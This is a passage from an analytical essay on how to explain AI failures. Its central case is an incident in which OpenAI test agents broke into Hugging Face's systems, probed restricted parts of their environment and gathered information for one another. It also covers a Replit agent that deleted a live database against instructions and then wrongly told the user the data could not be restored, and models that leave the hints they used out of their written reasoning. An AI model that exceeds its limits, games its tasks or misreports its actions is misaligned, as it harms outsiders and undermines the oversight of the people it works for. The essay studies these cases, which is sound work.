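The word can also suggest a machine that has turned against its makers. There is little evidence for that in the Hugging Face attack, which grew out of the agents' efforts to pass a test. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting information for the group, so the test doesn't explain everything the agents did.

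### Misaligned models or a badly run test

A model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developers didn't intend. The essay *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that people who played the incident down by calling it anything other than "a misaligned AI going rogue" were missing the point. The evidence for misalignment is good. Agents recognised a limit and went past it, and their environment didn't force them to, since some other agents refused. OpenAI also found that during one of the main model's training runs, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment that they weren't supposed to touch, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it.

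Difficult tasks seem to have made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than any other:

$$\frac{93/198}{7/700} \approx 47$$

This fits OpenAI's view that the models kept looking for riskier methods when they should have given up. But agents that solve a task finish early and have less reason to ask for help, which would also raise the ratio.

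The other explanation was human failure. The security engineer Marius Horatau argued in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026) that OpenAI had put a model trained to find weaknesses into an environment it hadn't designed to hold hostile software. Engineers have known for decades to expect containment to fail and to limit the damage in advance. OpenAI's staff also let the tests continue after two alarms. The company had left off protections it already owned. In a later test, its ordinary ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

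Higgins (2026) took this reading further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, writing that the agents had not been "cheating" or "hacking" but were "not properly restricted". He was right that the restrictions were weak, which made the attack on Hugging Face possible, but this doesn't explain why the agents attempted it. Both OpenAI and the outside investigators found that the agents were cheating.

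For the most part the two readings don't compete. The chance that a test harms outsiders can be written as a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{escape} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it} \mid \text{escape})$$

Misalignment raises the first factor, weak security the second and poor supervision the third. If any factor had been zero, Hugging Face would have been safe, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the break-in was the models' fault. Of the three causal questions, misalignment mainly answers why such a system could fail this way, and the human failures answer why the fault reached outsiders. Zvi Mowshowitz had given a similar account in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, calling the episode a failure of supervision "on top of the misalignment and infrastructure failures".

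Each explanation has been confirmed on the question it answers. The origin of the misalignment is less certain. OpenAI wrote only that rewarding such behaviour "may have contributed". The Decoder reported that METR wants future investigators to have access to training data, and ideally to run ablations that leave out parts of it. Nobody has published such an ablation for this model.

According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. This makes a cause unique to OpenAI less likely, but other companies could easily have both the same training methods and the same weaknesses in their test environments.

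### Who answers for a misaligned model

The readings do differ on what was to blame. OpenAI later wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and now attributed it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This shifts the emphasis from the company's defences to the model's behaviour, but it is not quite a reversal, since OpenAI's July statement had already called for better alignment.

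*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who concentrate on model behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk building OpenAI's defence for it. Calling the model misaligned is accurate, but people at OpenAI chose how to train it. The technical report supports the paper's concern about decisions, because OpenAI wrote there that it had trained the main model to be "highly persistent" and to work with other agents, two of the traits that made the attack possible.

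OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. An alert also might not have stopped the tests, since an alert on 27 June didn't.

The outside evidence is much better on the models than on the staff. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, mostly from the week of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The company's own response was outside their scope, so nearly everything public about what employees knew comes from OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that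 the technical report included no reasoning by employees, so readers can't tell why the staff on call thought the test could safely continue on 27 June. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries, and Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

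## Why early explanations go wrong

OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alarm on 27 June 2026. The alarm may have looked much less serious to the people on call that day than it does now that everyone knows about the break-in at Hugging Face. Knowing the outcome changes how people judge earlier events, which is one of several causes of bad explanations that have little to do with AI.

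### Knowing how it ended

The classic measurements of this effect date from 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence that presented one outcome as true. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so the sentence was false for three of them.

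Students who didn't know the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, on average. Those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. In terms of odds, the extra sentence multiplied the apparent chance of a British victory by

$$\frac{0.572/(1-0.572)}{0.338/(1-0.338)} \approx 2.6$$

Across four events and 24 comparisons, students always found the outcome they had read about more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading about an outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

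Students couldn't set aside their knowledge of the outcome when asked. In the second experiment, they tried to answer as if they didn't know it, and the effect was still 9.2 points. In the third, they guessed how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and failures from 2024 and 2025. But researchers have found hindsight bias in hundreds of other studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, so the general effect is better supported than the results of the original experiments.

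Hindsight mostly distorts explanations of why a company didn't catch a fault in its AI. Once people have seen Gemini's pictures, a request for German soldiers seems an obvious thing to test. Before the launch, Google's testers had to choose from an enormous number of possible requests without knowing which would cause trouble. Critics can also say after any failure that the company should have tested more. To show negligence, they need evidence from before the failure, such as the doubts OpenAI's own testers had about the flattering update.

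People who grade early explanations years later have the same problem. Blaming the lidar for the crash in Tempe looks careless to anyone who has read the investigators' table of what the software detected, but engineers that week had only a video. (The 1975 experiments varied what people knew about outcomes, not causes, so this is an extension of the finding.)

### One cause or several

Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that looking for a single "root cause" is "fundamentally wrong". Hospitals, power stations and transport systems have many layers of defence, which stop most faults before they do harm. A serious accident therefore happens only when several small faults occur together, each necessary but not enough by itself.

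In logical terms, the failure $F$ happens only when all of its contributing causes are present:

$$F = A \wedge B \wedge C$$

If a failure needed $A$, $B$ and $C$ together, it would not have happened without $A$, but the same is true of $B$ and $C$. Which one people call the root cause depends partly on what they want to change. An engineer may choose the bug, and a regulator may choose the approval process that let it through.

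Cook also argues that complex systems always run with flaws in them. If so, anyone who searches a system after a failure will find a flaw, whether or not that flaw contributed. After both ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's extremist posts, people searched the available system prompts and found a suspicious line, but the companies later ruled that line out or blamed different ones.

Sidney Dekker, who writes about accident investigation, says in a chapter called *Cause is Something You Construct* that people feel pressure to name a cause quickly because not knowing is frightening, they want to start on a remedy and adjust their own behaviour, and some want punishment. He also rejects the idea that every accident comes from either human error or mechanical failure. Engineers who built or ran a failed system may also be so uncomfortable that they want the investigation over and settle for a simple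 cause, according to *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap.

But some failures do have one decisive fault. Cook's argument applies to systems with heavy defences, and chatbots often have few. Nobody reads ChatGPT's answer before the user does, so a single bug in the step that picks words can fill the screen with nonsense. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a similar failure in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed patients in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error suggesting that it hadn't, so the technician gave another dose. Investigators proved that the software was at fault, though several programmers and executives had contributed to the machine's design.

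Engineers can test whether a fault is decisive by removing it from the broken system to see whether the failure stops, and adding it to a working system to see whether the failure starts. The first test alone can mislead. When Microsoft limited the length of Bing Chat sessions, hostile replies became rarer, but long sessions were at most part of the cause. If a fault passes both tests, calling it "the cause" is reasonable shorthand. If it does harm only in combination with other changes, as OpenAI believes happened with the flattery, the shorthand leaves out those other changes, which engineers need to know about.

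A root cause also has to be something that contributed to the failure. People can reasonably disagree about whether to emphasise Uber's software or its supervision of drivers, but they can't reasonably blame the lidar for missing the pedestrian, because it detected her.

### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system that they had little control over. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here the person protects the machine's reputation.

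Elish's main examples are older than modern AI. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It came out later that managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

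In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. A CNN report on the official findings focused on the pilots' confusion and didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one. By then, months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer, and The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake". A handful of cases can't show that the delay kept blame off the technicians, especially as they had no way of seeing the malfunction. But it is plausible that people blame the operator most readily when they know little about the machine.

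The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. The press soon focused on the operator, and the police chief who thought Uber was probably not at fault would not rule out charges against the operator. But federal investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Even when a person did help cause an accident, blaming them can make it easy to stop looking for other causes.

Because a chatbot has no human operator, people tend to blame its users. In *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (2019), Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé analysed news stories about Microsoft's Tay. Responsibility was attributed to Twitter users more than twice as often as to Microsoft, according to a summary in Brantner and Saurwein's *Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (2021). The sample ran from April to November 2016, so the finding describes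 coverage after the first week. Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues criticised the coverage as simplistic, but they also wrote that Tay became racist because of its "machine-learning nature", a cause nobody has established.

Coverage of automation in general looks different. Brantner and Saurwein examined 1,176 Austrian news items from 1991 to 2018 and found 296 statements about who was responsible for a problem or for solving it. Of these, 44.6% pointed to industry and only 6.8% to individuals. But fewer than one item in seven contained any such statement, and the study wasn't limited to accidents, so it doesn't show whom reporters blame right after a failure.

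Experiments on ordinary people also give conflicting results. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, from the Society for Risk Analysis, reports that result for partly automated cars. Other researchers have found that people blame the machine less than the human when both make a mistake. Blame also depends on which details people are given. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the user less responsible when the story also included the developer's part, but their view of the AI hardly changed. In the first week after a real failure, the public often knows what the users did and almost nothing about what the developer did. That alone could push blame towards the users.

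People can also blame the machine itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that talk of a self-driving car's poor judgement or a "rogue" chatbot can divert attention from the people who built and ran the system.

### Asking the model what happened

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. It admitted the deletion, said that it had "panicked", and told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and recovered the data.

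The agent's three statements had different sources. The deletion command was probably still in the text the agent was working from, so the agent could report it correctly. Whether Replit could restore a database depended on the company's servers, so the agent would have had to look that up or test it. The remark about panic was a claim about the agent's own workings, phrased the way a person might apologise. Grok's changing accounts of its extremist posts also mixed material from the prompt with guesswork.

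Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. That remedy suggests that one cause was the agent's permission to delete real data, which the word "panicked" leaves out.

Researchers have tried to find out whether models can report on their own workings at all. Getting the answer right isn't enough. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model may correctly call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, only because training taught it to. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts Lindsey's four criteria for a genuine report:

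- It describes the internal state correctly.
- It depends on that state, so changing the state changes the report.
- The model doesn't work the answer out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model has some internal representation of being in the state, and doesn't simply turn the state into words.

Lindsey tested the second criterion with *concept injection*. Researchers add a pattern of activity that represents a concept to the model's internal calculations, then check whether the model's account of itself changes to match. Sometimes it does. Lindsey concluded that models can report accurately but do so inconsistently, and that some of their apparent introspection is invented. The mechanistic study disturbed the model at different positions and identified internal components that affect whether the model reports a disturbance and where it says the disturbance occurred. This is good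 evidence that some reports have an internal cause.

Other tests of models' self-reports have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which a model learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model could after training on records of that behaviour. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers were no closer to its own internal probabilities than other models' answers were. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), research on such judgements found that similarity between models explained most of the apparent advantage of self-reports.

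The most relevant result for anyone investigating a failure is that models used hints researchers had planted in their prompts, but mentioned them in their written reasoning only a minority of the time. People have a similar weakness. In experiments from the 1970s, participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that couldn't have been the real ones.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, compare two cases. In the first, a model described how it had written a creative piece, and they argue that this isn't introspection. In the second, a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that people suspected when ChatGPT produced nonsense, and they accept this as a minimal example of introspection. If the model inferred its temperature from the randomness of its own text, the case would fail Lindsey's third criterion.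 The inference could still be useful to an investigator, although anyone else could make it from the same text.

Even a model that could report its own calculations perfectly would have no information about most layers of a deployed system, so an agent's account is most useful as a guide to what to check. Lemkin could test the agent's claim about the rollback in minutes, though nobody had a way to test its claim that it panicked.

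### Who gains from which explanation

A company benefits from an explanation that makes the fault sound small, temporary and already fixed. Blaming a software bug serves this purpose better than blaming a management decision, and blaming someone else serves it better still. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and finds that statements obtained by journalists or regulators often blamed a user or a third party. For example, when a hospital algorithm for detecting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers could adjust it themselves.

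Volunteered explanations were rare. Of the 163 reports that the database's editors had labelled as responses to an incident, only about 3% were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Richards and colleagues thought that even these contained nothing specific about what the company had learned. Their figures probably understate how much companies disclose, because the database depends on submissions. The researchers also collected the data in March 2025, before Anthropic and OpenAI published more detailed postmortems.

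Critics gain when a failure seems to confirm what they have long argued, and they can make a warning about untrustworthy training data or reckless companies fit almost any incident. Rivals gain when the fault seems specific to one company. Elon Musk owned a competing AI company when he accused Google of building politics into Gemini. Journalists need an explanation before their deadline, and an expert with a vivid guess is easier to quote than one who says that nobody knows yet. If an article quotes three experts who guess the same cause and leaves out seven who declined to guess, readers may think that experts agree.

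A motive doesn't make a claim false. The president of Velodyne had an obvious interest in defending the company's lidar after the Tempe crash, but was right that it should have detected the pedestrian. It is more useful to ask whether the speaker would have made the same statement $s$ if the claim were false. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid s)}{P(\text{false} \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(s \mid \text{true})}{P(s \mid \text{false})}$$

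Embarrassing admissions are better evidence than reassurances, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company says that a fault affected few users, and a reader starts out undecided about whether that is true. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 75% of the time when it was false, the reader should be only about 55% confident. Now suppose the company admits that it overruled its own testers. If it would admit this 20% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, a reader who started out equally undecided should be about 95% confident.

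Companies are cautious about explaining failures because a postmortem can become evidence in a lawsuit and a false statement can bring a separate penalty. The safest statement is therefore short and literally true, with the worst facts left out, as in Cruise's first account of its crash. In US federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was negligent, but several appeals courts have refused to extend this protection to internal reports on what went wrong. A company may then find it safer to fix a fault than to explain it. By contrast, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on the probable cause of air accidents out of civil suits for damages.

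Lawsuits can also force companies to release information they would never have volunteered. Richards and colleagues found that responses about government uses of AI mostly came through existing channels such as the courts and publicly funded research. Detroit police changed their facial recognition rules after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

### The case for explaining early

Early explanations are still worth attempting, despite the many sources of error, because many failures never get a postmortem and some tests are possible only in the first few days, before the evidence disappears. Microsoft deleted Tay's tweets within hours, and Google removed bad search answers by hand while people were still trying to reproduce them.

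People also have to act before they know what went wrong. Developers who relied on Claude Code in March 2026 had to decide, weeks before Anthropic's explanation, whether to change their settings or switch to another tool. A rough guess can be good enough for that decision, provided they drop it when better evidence arrives.

Early claims can also prompt a company to disclose more. OpenAI confirmed that it was adding words to people's requests after a user got DALL-E 2 to show them on signs in its images, and an xAI co-founder confirmed a hidden instruction after users got Grok to reveal it. Both companies might have disclosed these facts anyway, but neither had done so before outsiders found them. Public anger alone prompts disclosure less reliably. In the AI Incident Database, the most controversial incidents have the most responses, but Richards and colleagues found that many of these came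 from victims, campaigners and legislators rather than the companies responsible.

A mistaken explanation can still be useful if others can find the mistake. The early claim that GPT-4 had forgotten how to recognise primes was misleading, but critics could see the flaw in the test and correct it themselves. The useful early claims had practices like these in common:

| Practice | Example | What it made possible |
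|---|---|---|
| Give the full input, including earlier turns | Tay's "repeat after me" exchanges | Separating dictated tweets from the bot's other replies |
| Compare versions that differ in few respects | GPT-4's dated releases | Showing that behaviour had changed, and when |
| Report every attempt | The 92 trials of Twitter's photo cropping | Estimating how much of the result was chance |
| Save records before a fix | Transcripts of Claude Code sessions | Counting the same behaviour before and after a change |
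| Leave corrections visible | The withdrawn theory that Tay reused dictated phrases | Seeing which evidence had changed the author's mind |

OpenAI's goblin audit used several of the same practices from inside the company, which is why outsiders could check some of its reasoning.

Choosing a test that could prove the explanation wrong was the most valuable practice and one of the rarest. One user thought of such a test for DALL-E 2, where the signs in its pictures could have disproved the explanation. The user had a result the same day and didn't need access to OpenAI's records.
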